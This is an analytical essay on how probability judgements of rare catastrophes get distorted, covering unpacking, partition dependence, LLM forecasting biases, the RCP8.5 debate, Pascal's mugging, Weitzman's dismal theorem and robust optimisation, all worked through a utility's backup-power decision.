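Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Carter's victory seemed more likely to those who had imagined it than to those who had imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it did not change their predictions of the team's season record.

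Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to picture, whether or not anyone has explained it. These experiments are only indirect evidence about disasters, because a close election and a football season are familiar events with substantial probabilities.

Research on causes of death is closer to the utility's problem. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. This pattern could arise without vivid fears, because people who are unsure of the numbers tend to guess towards the middle. But people also overestimated some causes relative to others that were equally common. The researchers attributed this to influences such as how memorable the causes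 were and how often people heard about them.

Descriptions matter as well. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that description H brings to mind, and s(A) is the same for its alternative, the judged probability of H is

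s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

Listing the ways H could happen, called unpacking, usually increases its support, s(H). Suppose the utility's engineers give "a long outage" a support of 1 and "no long outage" a support of 99, so they put p at 1%. Someone then asks them about "a long outage caused by storms, floods or a cyberattack". If they give those causes supports of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 1.5 and p rises to 1.5/100.5, or 1.49%. That is above the break-even probability of 1.39%, so the utility buys the backup plan even though nobody has learned anything new about the grid.

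Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect in physicians. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% even though exactly one outcome must happen. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. When students estimated the chances of only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. People therefore seem to overrate an outcome because its alternatives are lumped together, not simply because they are asked about it.

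The effect can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. One version named sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and the other named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. With the longer list, 32% of the students ordered a brain scan, compared with 20% with the shorter one.

Giving each cause in a list its own probability can lower people's estimate of the total risk instead of raising it. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants then rated the likelihood of infection on an unnumbered slider, scored from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56 when one species of flea caused all the infections, 61 when the description listed seven species, and 48 when it also gave each species' probability,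 although these added up to the same 58%. In another experiment, adding a second cause with a probability of 0.001% lowered the rated likelihood of a drug's side effect, even though it raised the actual probability.

A report that divides a long outage into ten causes at 0.2% each might therefore make the board less worried than one that only lists the causes. But participants in these experiments read an event's exact total probability before rating how likely it felt. Those totals were above 50%, so it is unclear whether the effect is as large at 1 or 2%.

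### The length of the list

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, describe a related bias called partition dependence. People who divide probability among a list of events seem to start with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. In five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis.

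*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) models a judged probability as a mixture of the person's underlying belief and an equal share for each possible outcome. Even a slight pull towards equal shares matters for rare events. If an engineer believes an event has a 0.5% probability and gives equal shares a weight of only 2%, the judged probability is about 1.5% when the only two outcomes are that the event happens or doesn't.

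| List the engineer sees | Equal share for a long outage | Judged p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of long outage and nine kinds of ordinary year | 10% | 0.69% | Do not buy |
| A long outage or no long outage | 50% | 1.49% | Buy |
| Nine kinds of long outage and one entry for an ordinary year | 90% | 2.29% | Buy |

Workshops on catastrophes tend to produce lists like the third one. Asking for probability ranges may not help, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper limits also depend on the list. An ambiguity set built from such ranges has the same bias.

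*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a more charitable interpretation. Someone with no reason to think any listed outcome more likely than another may sensibly start by giving each an equal probability, and this starting point should matter less as evidence accumulates. Equal probabilities are reasonable for the finishing order of unknown horses, but they are a poor starting point for the utility, which has reason to think a long outage less likely than an ordinary year.

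In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four studies from a 2003 paper by Fox and Rottenstreich, using 603 American participants. Some participants estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, and their median answer was 24%. Others estimated the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven, and their median answer was 15%. Most of the other estimates differed in a similar way, but the effects were usually smaller than in 2003.

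The study of choices did not replicate. In 2003, 23% of participants chose a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Partition dependence is therefore well supported for judgements but less so for choices.

Sonnemann and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found signs of the bias in a real market, using data on horse-race betting from 1992 to 2001 that covered 6.3 million starts. Bettors gave long shots higher chances when fewer horses were running, as they would if their estimates were pulled towards equal chances for every horse. If competition and experience do not remove the bias from betting odds, a utility should not expect one workshop to remove it.

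### Weight that comes from counting

Planners often set a minimum probability for every scenario because they do not want to assign zero to something that could happen. Suppose the utility's minimum is 0.2% and it considers one scenario, in which a storm destroys the northern line. The average yearly cost is 0.8 million without the plan and 5.08 million with it. A language model then produces ten variants, in which the storm comes in November or January, or brings down a different tower. At 0.2% each, their total probability is 2%, which raises the average yearly cost to 8 million without the plan and 5.8 million with it. The utility therefore buys the plan, as it would have done with only seven variants.

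The error comes from applying a minimum meant for one kind of event to every retelling of it. The sum would be correct if the ten stories were separate dangers and evidence supported 0.2% for each.

Contamination sets avoid this mistake because ε doesn't depend on the number of stories. A model that treats all its scenarios as equally likely has no such protection, so ten outage stories among 500 scenarios also give p = 2%.

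### Searches that look only for trouble

A generator that looks for large losses produces an unrepresentative sample. The utility could correct its shifted storm simulation with importance weights because it knew both distributions. A language model asked for "severe but plausible outages" provides no such weights, so the share of its stories that end in disaster can't be used to estimate p.

A warning is evidence of danger only if it is more likely when the grid is weak than when it is sound. Suppose the board thinks there is a 70% chance that the grid is sound and p is 0.5%, and a 30% chance that it is weak and p is 3%, for an average of 1.25%. An engineer who was not asked for warnings raises an alarm. If she would do so 80% of the time on a weak grid and 20% of the time on a sound one, the probability that p is 3% rises to 63%. The average rises to 2.1%, and the utility should buy. A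 language model instructed to write a warning will write one whether the grid is weak or sound, so its warning should leave the average at 1.25%.

A generated story can still be valuable if it describes something the utility can check. If the story mentions flooded generators, a site survey may show that the generators are too low. The evidence then comes from the survey, although the story led the utility to do it.

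Choosing the scenario with the highest loss estimate adds another bias. Suppose 100 scenarios would each actually cost 400 million, but the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 80 million. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the scenario that looks costliest will appear to cost about 600 million. Similarly, a search for the worst storm in a simulator tends to find storms whose severity the simulator overestimates. If p is 1.2% and the plan prevents 90% of the damage, the plan appears to save 6.5 million a year but actually saves 4.3 million, which is less than its price.

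As with a second simulator, an independent second estimate of the chosen scenario's cost corrects much of this overestimate. When scenarios differ in true cost, the one with the largest estimate probably does cost more than average, but less than its estimate. If true costs had a spread of 60 million around an average of 400 million, with the same estimation errors, the largest of 100 estimates would be about 650 million, and the true cost of that scenario would average about 490 million.

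Errors in probability and damage multiply each other. The plan appears to save 10.8 million a year with ten variants at 0.2% each and a loss of 600 million, but 0.72 million, a fifteenth as much, with one story and a loss of 400 million.

### News, stories and AI forecasts

Language models can also become too confident that something will happen when they read more about it. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, September 2026) tested small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from prediction platforms. The answer was yes for only 15% of the questions. In the runs that used news, the average forecast probability of yes rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five.

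Events that receive more coverage may be more likely, so comparing them with less-covered events does not by itself establish a bias. But when one model answered the same 500 questions with and without a news search, its average forecast was 49% with the search and 33% without it. The search also worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. Forecasting 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than either result. Even adding five articles written to favour neither answer raised the average forecasts by 3 to 7 percentage points.

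The news slightly improved the model's ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones, but it made the model's probabilities too high overall. The model's score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 when it made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. The score was 0.184 when it used fewer, more relevant articles and a prompt that stressed base rates.

These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The leading forecasting bots now tie with professional forecasters, which would be hard with a bias this large. A utility that runs a small model on its own computers should still check whether the model's estimate of p rises with the number of articles about power cuts.

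Fiction can also make forecasts less accurate. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025), Lu asked 12 models for forecasts on 334 questions. In one version, the model gave a probability directly. In the other, it wrote a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discussed the event. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model with direct questions, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

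With the script, two Claude models assigned a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. These forecasts were too low, so the experiment does not show that stories make events seem more likely. A planner can reasonably conclude that a model should write its disaster story and estimate the probability in separate steps.

Asking a model to imagine scenarios before it answers may be fairly harmless. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions, using four models from 2024. The average forecast was 44.4% when the prompt told models to consider hypothetical scenarios and 45.3% when it simply asked the question, and accuracy did not clearly change. These models showed no sign of the effect Carroll found in students, but the questions were not about catastrophes,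 and the prompt did not ask the models to imagine one particular outcome.

### A worst case that became business as usual

In the best-known example, from climate research, many people came to treat a severe scenario as a forecast. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that readers would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can estimate their probabilities as a physicist would for a natural process.

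Schneider's concern was reasonable. In the same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probability range for future warming in which they treated the scenarios as equally likely. The range therefore depended partly on how many scenarios the modelling teams happened to write at each level of emissions.

A later set had four scenarios, each named for the extra heating it would cause by 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reached 8.5 watts per square metre. It was near the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy published by then, and its designers did not estimate its likelihood. Many studies of climate damage nevertheless called it "business as usual", probably in part because the set offered few alternatives for a world without climate policy.

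In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the practice of presenting RCP8.5, a worst-case emissions scenario, as the likely outcome. The scenario generally required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C. They argued that treating the worst case as likely makes the problem look harder to solve than it is.

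Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in 2020. They pointed out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that fossil-fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. Defenders also note that feedbacks such as thawing permafrost could produce very high greenhouse gas concentrations from lower emissions, and that strong simulated warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

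These are good reasons to run RCP8.5 as a stress test, but not to call it the expected outcome for 2100, because agreement over 15 years is weak evidence that coal use will grow for another 80. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low. By 2026, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues had designed the scenarios for CMIP7, the latest international comparison of climate models. These include a high-emissions case below the old top level, which the designers considered implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. They still did not attach probabilities to the scenarios.

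The utility could make the same mistake when it reuses a number from an earlier report. The first report might use p = 3% as the top of a range, to check whether the backup plan would be worth buying on a weak grid. A later report might then copy the 3% as the outage rate "without further investment". The utility would then pay up to 10.8 million a year for backup, although its simulator's estimate of 1.2% would justify only 4.3 million. Printing each scenario's purpose beside its numbers would make this mistake less likely.

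### Dangers that receive too little weight

The opposite error is just as well documented. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that divided the possible reasons a car would not start into branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

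Another group saw a tree without three of the named branches. They should have moved the missing causes to "all other problems", raising its share from 7.8% to 46.8%, but they raised it only to 14.0%. Experienced mechanics did about as badly. Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar mistake among Stanford physicians who were given a list of possible diagnoses for a patient's pain. Those whose list named two diagnoses gave 50% to "none of the above", while those whose list named five gave a total of 69% to the three other diagnoses and "none of the above".

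The same bias towards equal shares can therefore give a danger too much weight or too little, depending on how the list divides the possibilities. Equal shares would give the three missing branches and "all other problems" four-sevenths of the total in the full tree, but only a quarter once they are combined into one branch. Fox and Clemen argue that older explanations, such as people forgetting causes they cannot see, do not fully account for this kind of result.

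A pruned list can also make the utility spend too much on the wrong protection. Suppose that 46.8% of long outages would come from floods and cyberattacks that also disable the generators, but the list puts these under "other" and the engineers estimate their share at 14%. They think the plan saves an average of 310 million in a long outage, when it saves 192 million. If p is 2%, they buy the plan because it seems to save 6.2 million a year, but it saves only 3.8 million. They may also never consider moving the generators to higher ground.

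Experience makes people underrate rare events in another way. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues gave students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read these odds, 64% took the certain loss. Others learned about the options by pressing buttons as many times as they liked and seeing the results. Only 28% of them took the certain loss.

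They had usually tried each option only about seven times. Seven tries leave a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss, so many had no way of knowing about it. Later research suggests that such unlucky samples explain much, but not all, of the difference.

The utility's control-room staff are in a similar position. Even if p were 3%, they would have a 54% chance of seeing no long outage in 20 years. The board reads vivid descriptions of outages. The two groups could easily disagree about the plan because the staff have learned from experience and the board from reports, and neither source gives a reliable estimate of p.

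### Remedies

A cap on the total probability of all long outages is the simplest remedy for counting errors. The utility first estimates p as a whole, perhaps from the records of other grids, which gave 0.71% earlier. It then divides that figure among the stories, so ten variants receive 0.071% each and an eleventh reduces the share of the others. The cap goes wrong when a story describes a real danger that the original estimate left out. If cyberattacks added another 0.9%, the true total would be 1.61% and the utility should buy, but a fixed cap would hide this. The utility should therefore raise the cap when there is separate evidence for a new cause, and not merely because someone has written another story. (A cap also gives little protection when possible losses have no upper limit.)

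Merging variants reduces the count, but similar wording is a poor guide to which ones to merge. Two storms that each cost 400 million without the plan and 45 million with it can share one entry, even if one involves ice and the other wind. A storm that floods the generators needs its own entry, even if its description differs by only one sentence, because the plan no longer helps. Since merging creates a new list, the engineers should also estimate p after dividing the same events in at least one other way. If the decision changes with the list, they do not yet have a reliable estimate.

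Asking for benign counterparts, such as a severe storm in which the lines hold, makes ordinary outcomes as detailed as disasters. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the main event. In the earlier example, unpacking might raise the support for "no long outage" from 99 to 120, which would lower p from 1.49% to 1.23%. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. But the utility could make p as low as it liked by adding enough benign scenarios. Counterparts are most useful for identifying what separates a bad outcome from a good one, such as whether a particular tower stands, because engineers can then investigate it.

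Planners can also cancel part of the bias by changing how they ask for probabilities. In the model that Clemen and Ulu use, when people judge one event against its alternative, the bias adds the same amount to their answer whatever the event, so subtracting one answer from another removes that amount. Suppose the engineer with a 2% pull towards equal shares believes that 5% of years have an outage of more than a day, including 0.5% with a long one. Asked directly about long outages, she says 1.49%. If she is instead asked about all outages of more than a day, and then about those that are not long, she says 5.90% and 5.41%. The difference is 0.49%, very close to her real belief. Rounding can ruin this method, because answers of 6% and 5% would give an estimate of 1%.

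Prompts have helped language models less. In tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, prompts about base rates improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.014, which could have been due to chance. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.030, a clear effect. A utility would probably gain more from changing what a model reads and how its answers are combined.

The utility can also calculate how much each scenario adds to the value of a policy. A storm with a 0.2% probability adds 0.2% of 360 million, or 0.72 million a year, to the value of the backup plan. An earthquake that would destroy the network whether or not it had generators adds nothing, so the board need not discuss it when deciding on this plan, however frightening it is. A flood that disables the generators also adds nothing to the plan's value, but it may justify moving them.

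Analysts should test how the decision changes when they remove groups of related scenarios, as well as single ones. If ten variants of a storm have a total probability of 2%, removing any one leaves 1.8% and the utility still makes the purchase, so each variant looks unimportant, even though removing all ten reverses the decision. The board can then ask what evidence supports the 2% total, which is easier to answer than ten separate questions about 0.2%.

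The utility can measure the cost and benefit of protection on held-out data, which played no part in choosing the policy. For each policy, it reports the cost in ordinary years and the cost in outage years from other grids. The backup plan might cost 5 million more than no plan in an ordinary year and 355 million less in an outage year, which gives the break-even probability of 1.39%.

These two figures show the board what it would be paying for before anyone proposes a probability. The board still needs a separate estimate of the probability, and the outage data may have its own selection bias. Engineers write detailed reports mostly about the worst blackouts, so a test based on those reports will overstate the usual cost of an outage and the value of backup.

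## Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A cap on the total probability of long outages limits how much a large number of stories can sway the utility, but it does not limit the damage in each story. Suppose a language model writes that a long outage would set off a chain of events ending in a loss of a billion billion, and that the generators would prevent this. If the board gives this story a chance of one in a billion a year, the expected loss is 1 billion a year, or 200 times the price of the backup plan. A second story, in which the generators themselves cause the disaster, could reverse the decision just as easily.

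The general argument has four steps:

1. A planner should choose the policy with the smallest expected loss.
2. Losses have no upper limit.
3. Some catastrophes that people can describe are so large that their low probability does not make up for their size.
4. Those catastrophes therefore dominate every choice.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because probabilities might shrink faster than losses grow.

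### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, argued that one respectable way of assigning probabilities does not shrink them fast enough as the threatened loss grows. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows denote repeated powers, and even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of 3s more than 7 trillion levels high.

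A formal version of Occam's razor sets a hypothesis's prior probability by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, halving the probability for each extra bit. A short program can describe the number 3^^^^3, so the threatened loss grows far faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that an AI following this rule exactly would have no instinct to dismiss the stranger's threat.

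Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, 99 more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

The stranger might be just as likely to do the opposite of what he says, but Yudkowsky points out that the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly before we could ignore them. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, any difference between the two probabilities that is not itself absurdly small would determine the decision.

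### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asks how much people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit of consumption in the distant future. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and suppose that an extra unit is worth 1/C². If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much. Apart from discounting, the amount people should give up is the average of 1/C², weighted by the probability of each value of C.

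Suppose first that the logarithm of C is normally distributed with a known standard deviation s. The probability of a fall of size y in the logarithm shrinks roughly like exp(−y²/2s²), while the value of an extra unit grows like exp(2y). The probability shrinks faster than the value grows, so the average value is finite.

In practice, economists have to estimate s from n observations. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student distribution, whose tail shrinks only as fast as 1/y^(n+k), where k represents the strength of prior knowledge. However large n is, exp(2y) eventually outgrows y^(n+k), so the average is infinite. This result, called the dismal theorem, follows from ordinary expected utility once the spread of outcomes is uncertain, and does not require any special dislike of ambiguity.

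The infinity can come from very far out in the tail. The product of the two terms starts to rise only when y exceeds about (n + k)/2. If n + k is 20, this happens only after consumption has fallen to about 1/22,000 of today's level, which nobody could survive. If n + k is 6, it happens at about 1/20 of today's level. The theorem is therefore most worrying when people know very little.

Weitzman makes the answer finite by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, which he derives from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If destruction counts as 100 times yearly consumption, the lowest level is about 1% of today's, and if it counts as 1,000 times, about 0.1%. The answer grows without limit as that valuation rises, so making it finite does not help much if nobody knows how to make the valuation.

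### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), and at more length in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One condition is that the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. This would commit society to spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

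The other condition is a heavy enough tail. Nordhaus looked at output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The chance that output fell to a fraction c or less of its earlier level shrank roughly like c^4.2 across all the disasters, and like c^2.4 across those with falls of more than 70%. If an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C^α when consumption is C, its average value is finite when the exponent on c is greater than α. Both estimates are above Weitzman's α of 2, which implies a finite average, though the second has a standard error of 0.75.

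Nordhaus seems to have made a slip in saying that, with an exponent of 3, α would have to be at least 4 to cause trouble. An α of 3 would be enough, because his condition uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he estimated. The sample also differs from a global collapse because it consists of disasters in single countries, which could often trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it.

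Nordhaus's test also assumes a heavy, power-law tail for consumption, while Weitzman's theorem produces one for the logarithm of consumption. Weitzman's version makes extreme falls far more likely. Sixty years of data cannot show which is right for events worse than any in the sample.

Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already answered that harm could be unlimited even if warming is not. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he added that his main ideas do not depend on the exact mathematics, and that small changes in the damage assumed at high temperatures can greatly change the recommended policy. Nordhaus seems right that the infinite result depends on particular assumptions, and Weitzman seems right that a finite result can depend on them just as much.

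Nordhaus points out that an expected loss can be infinite without affecting the choice between two policies, for example if neither policy can stop the worst asteroids.

### Why a KL ball makes the problem worse

Distributionally robust optimisation with a KL ball makes this problem worse, even though it does not rely on a single estimate of the probabilities. Suppose the utility's nominal p is still 0.2%, but the damage from a long outage now varies. It is at least 200 million, and the chance that it exceeds x million is (200/x)². The average is still 400 million, so the nominal expected loss is still 0.8 million a year.

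Let the radius be 0.0151 nats, the smallest value that justified buying backup when every long outage cost 400 million. The adversary can use the whole radius to make losses of at least x more likely.

| Loss of at least | Nominal yearly chance | Highest chance in the ball | Worst-case expected loss is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 in 50,000 | 0.36% | 7.2 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 1.25 million | 0.22% | 22 million |
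| 1 trillion | 1 in 12.5 billion | 0.10% | 985 million |
| 100 trillion | 1 in 125 trillion | 0.06% | 63 billion |

Between the second and third rows, the loss grows 100-fold and its nominal chance falls 10,000-fold, but the highest chance in the ball only about halves. The adversary needs roughly ε ln(ε/q) nats to raise an event's probability from q to ε. Because this amount depends on the logarithm of q, even a one-in-a-trillion event takes fairly few nats to inflate. As x grows, the highest chance shrinks only like 1/ln(x) while the loss grows like x, so their product grows without bound.

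The same thing happens for any positive radius and any power-law tail, even if the nominal average is finite. Brenner and Amin note that the dual formula gives a finite worst case only if the average of exp(L/λ) is finite for some λ. With a power-law tail, that average is infinite for every λ, because an exponential outgrows any power. An exponentially thin tail would satisfy the condition, because ln(1/q) would then grow in proportion to the loss.

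The backup plan still leaves 10% of the damage, so its worst case is also infinite and the rule cannot rank the two policies. This is easy to miss in a simulation, because a solver working with a finite sample of scenarios always returns a finite answer, capped by the largest loss in the sample. The costliest outage would typically be about 1 billion in 10,000 simulated years and about 11 billion in a million years. The answer keeps rising as the sample grows, but an analyst who runs only one sample size will not notice.

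### Bounding the loss or changing the set

If the loss cannot exceed some limit, the worst case is finite but depends largely on that limit. The table's last column also gives a lower bound on the worst case if losses stopped at each size. The utility could justify paying at least 6.5 million a year for a plan that prevents 90% of the damage if the limit is 2 billion, and at least 56 billion a year if it is 100 trillion.

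A limit of 2 billion may be reasonable for the company's owners, since they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Weitzman accepts such limits when a risk affects only one part of someone's wealth. But customers bear any damage above the limit, so a public authority could not use the same one.

Other ambiguity sets behave differently:

- The CVaR set for the worst 10% of years raises probabilities at most tenfold, so the worst case here is at most 8 million.
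- A Wasserstein ball that measures distance in money can raise the expected loss by no more than its radius.
- Contamination sets and total variation balls do not help, because they let the adversary place some probability on a loss of any size.

The first two sets limit the worst case by limiting the errors they allow for. If a flawed argument led the utility to put the probability of a disaster at one in a trillion when the true figure is one in a million, the CVaR set would allow for a probability of at most one in 100 billion. A CVaR set can therefore miss such errors, while a KL ball gives them too much weight.

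### A trilemma

Whichever ambiguity set a planner uses, they still have to decide whether to care about vast losses with tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every answer has an unattractive consequence.

In a thought experiment, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. Every swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 swaps she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so she will almost certainly die that night.

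There are three ways to respond:

- **Timidity**: at some point she refuses a swap, however much larger the prize, because of a tiny drop in probability.
- **Recklessness**: she accepts them all and gives up a certain good for almost no chance of a vast one.
- **Non-transitivity**: she holds that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

The same choice arises for losses. A reckless planner would accept any certain loss to avoid even a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. A timid planner sometimes treats a tiny rise in probability as worse than any increase in the size of the loss. Few people want to give up transitivity, because a planner without it may be unable to say which of three policies is best.

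### The price of a bound

Bounding the value of outcomes is one form of timidity. It stops the mugger because, beyond some point, larger promises add almost no value. But if the board counts every loss above 10 billion as 10 billion, it would prefer a 1% chance of losing 100 billion to a 1.01% chance of losing 10 billion. Beckstead and Thomas find bounds especially hard to accept for bad outcomes, since another year of suffering does not seem to matter less when many years came before it.

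A bound on total value can also make a choice depend on things nobody can affect. If total value has a ceiling and distant galaxies have already had wonderful histories, then ending extreme poverty on Earth might count for almost nothing. A bound on the utility company's finances avoids this objection because it describes what the company can lose rather than what matters.

### The price of a threshold

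Another proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. Bradley Monton defended a version in 2019. Under this rule, one can refuse Bostrom's mugger because the chance that he will keep his promise is small enough to ignore.

Ignoring every probability below Buffon's threshold can also mean ignoring real dangers, if they are divided finely enough. Suppose p is 2%, so the utility should clearly buy the backup plan. The chance of a long outage starting on any particular date is then about 0.0055%, which is below the threshold. A planner who lists 365 outages, one for each date, would ignore them all. Splitting one story into many can instead inflate a risk if each version gets a minimum probability.

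Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix they call tail discounting, which ignores an outcome, except to break ties, only if the total probability of outcomes at least that extreme is below the threshold. The 365 outages each cost 400 million, so the rule adds their probabilities. The total is 2%, which is above the threshold, so the outages count.

The repaired rule still gives strange results near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, a planner ignores a 0.0099% chance of losing a trillion but counts a 0.0101% chance of losing a million. The results also depend on how the planner groups decisions. If 300 independent dangers each have a probability of 0.0099%, the chance that at least one happens is about 2.9%. The planner counts this combined risk when considering protection against all the dangers together, but ignores every danger when considering them separately.

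### Priors that shrink with the size of the claim

In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger does not object to this reasoning. It gives Pascal a better answer than the one he ends up with, because larger promises are worth less if the chance of payment falls faster than the promised sum grows.

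The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why it might. If a claim implies that one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N could be in that position, so the claim's prior probability should shrink in proportion to N. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this penalty might lead people to dismiss such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. For example, one operator's mistake at a large dam might endanger a million people. Under Hanson's rule, that claim starts with a probability of one in a million, and evidence that multiplies its odds by 1,000 raises it only to about 0.1%, although an engineer could probably use a map to show within hours that the claim is more likely than that.

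Shrinking priors are still the most reasonable reply to a stranger with no evidence, because they allow for the possibility that his promise is false. But if probability falls only in inverse proportion to the loss, each tenfold increase in the loss adds the same amount to the expected loss, which therefore grows without limit. If probability falls with the inverse square of the loss, the expected loss is finite, but the worst-case expected loss over a KL ball is still infinite, as it was for the utility's power law.

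### Accepting the conclusion

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended a view he calls fanaticism, which is very close to recklessness. In its favour, intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, and people who hear about the mugger may really be doubting the stated probability.

Reckless theories also have serious drawbacks. Take the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a planner who maximises expected value would rather play again than keep any prize she could win. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory either leads to preferences like this or breaks an even more basic rule, that an option at least as good in every case is at least as good overall.

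Under weak assumptions, reckless planners would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that can build a utopia but instead devotes nearly all its resources to research into infinite rewards, even as it grows more and more certain that the research will fail.

A board that is unsure which theory is right may not be able to compromise by averaging them. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it should cap the losses it counts at 10 billion, gives 0.1% to the view that it should count them in full, and averages the two views using those weights. The average still has no upper limit, so a large enough loss determines the decision. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this and suggest that it may be a reason not to average over theories at all.

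### When a generator can always describe something worse

A language model can turn a loss of a billion into a loss of a billion billion by adding one word. The size of a loss in a generated story is therefore almost no evidence of what could happen, and a search that rewards large losses will keep finding larger ones. The utility should set the range of possible losses before it generates any scenarios. For example, 2 million customers losing 100 each a day for 30 days would lose 6 billion. The utility can then use the model to suggest how an outage could happen, and should require any story with a greater loss to include a mechanism that engineers can check.

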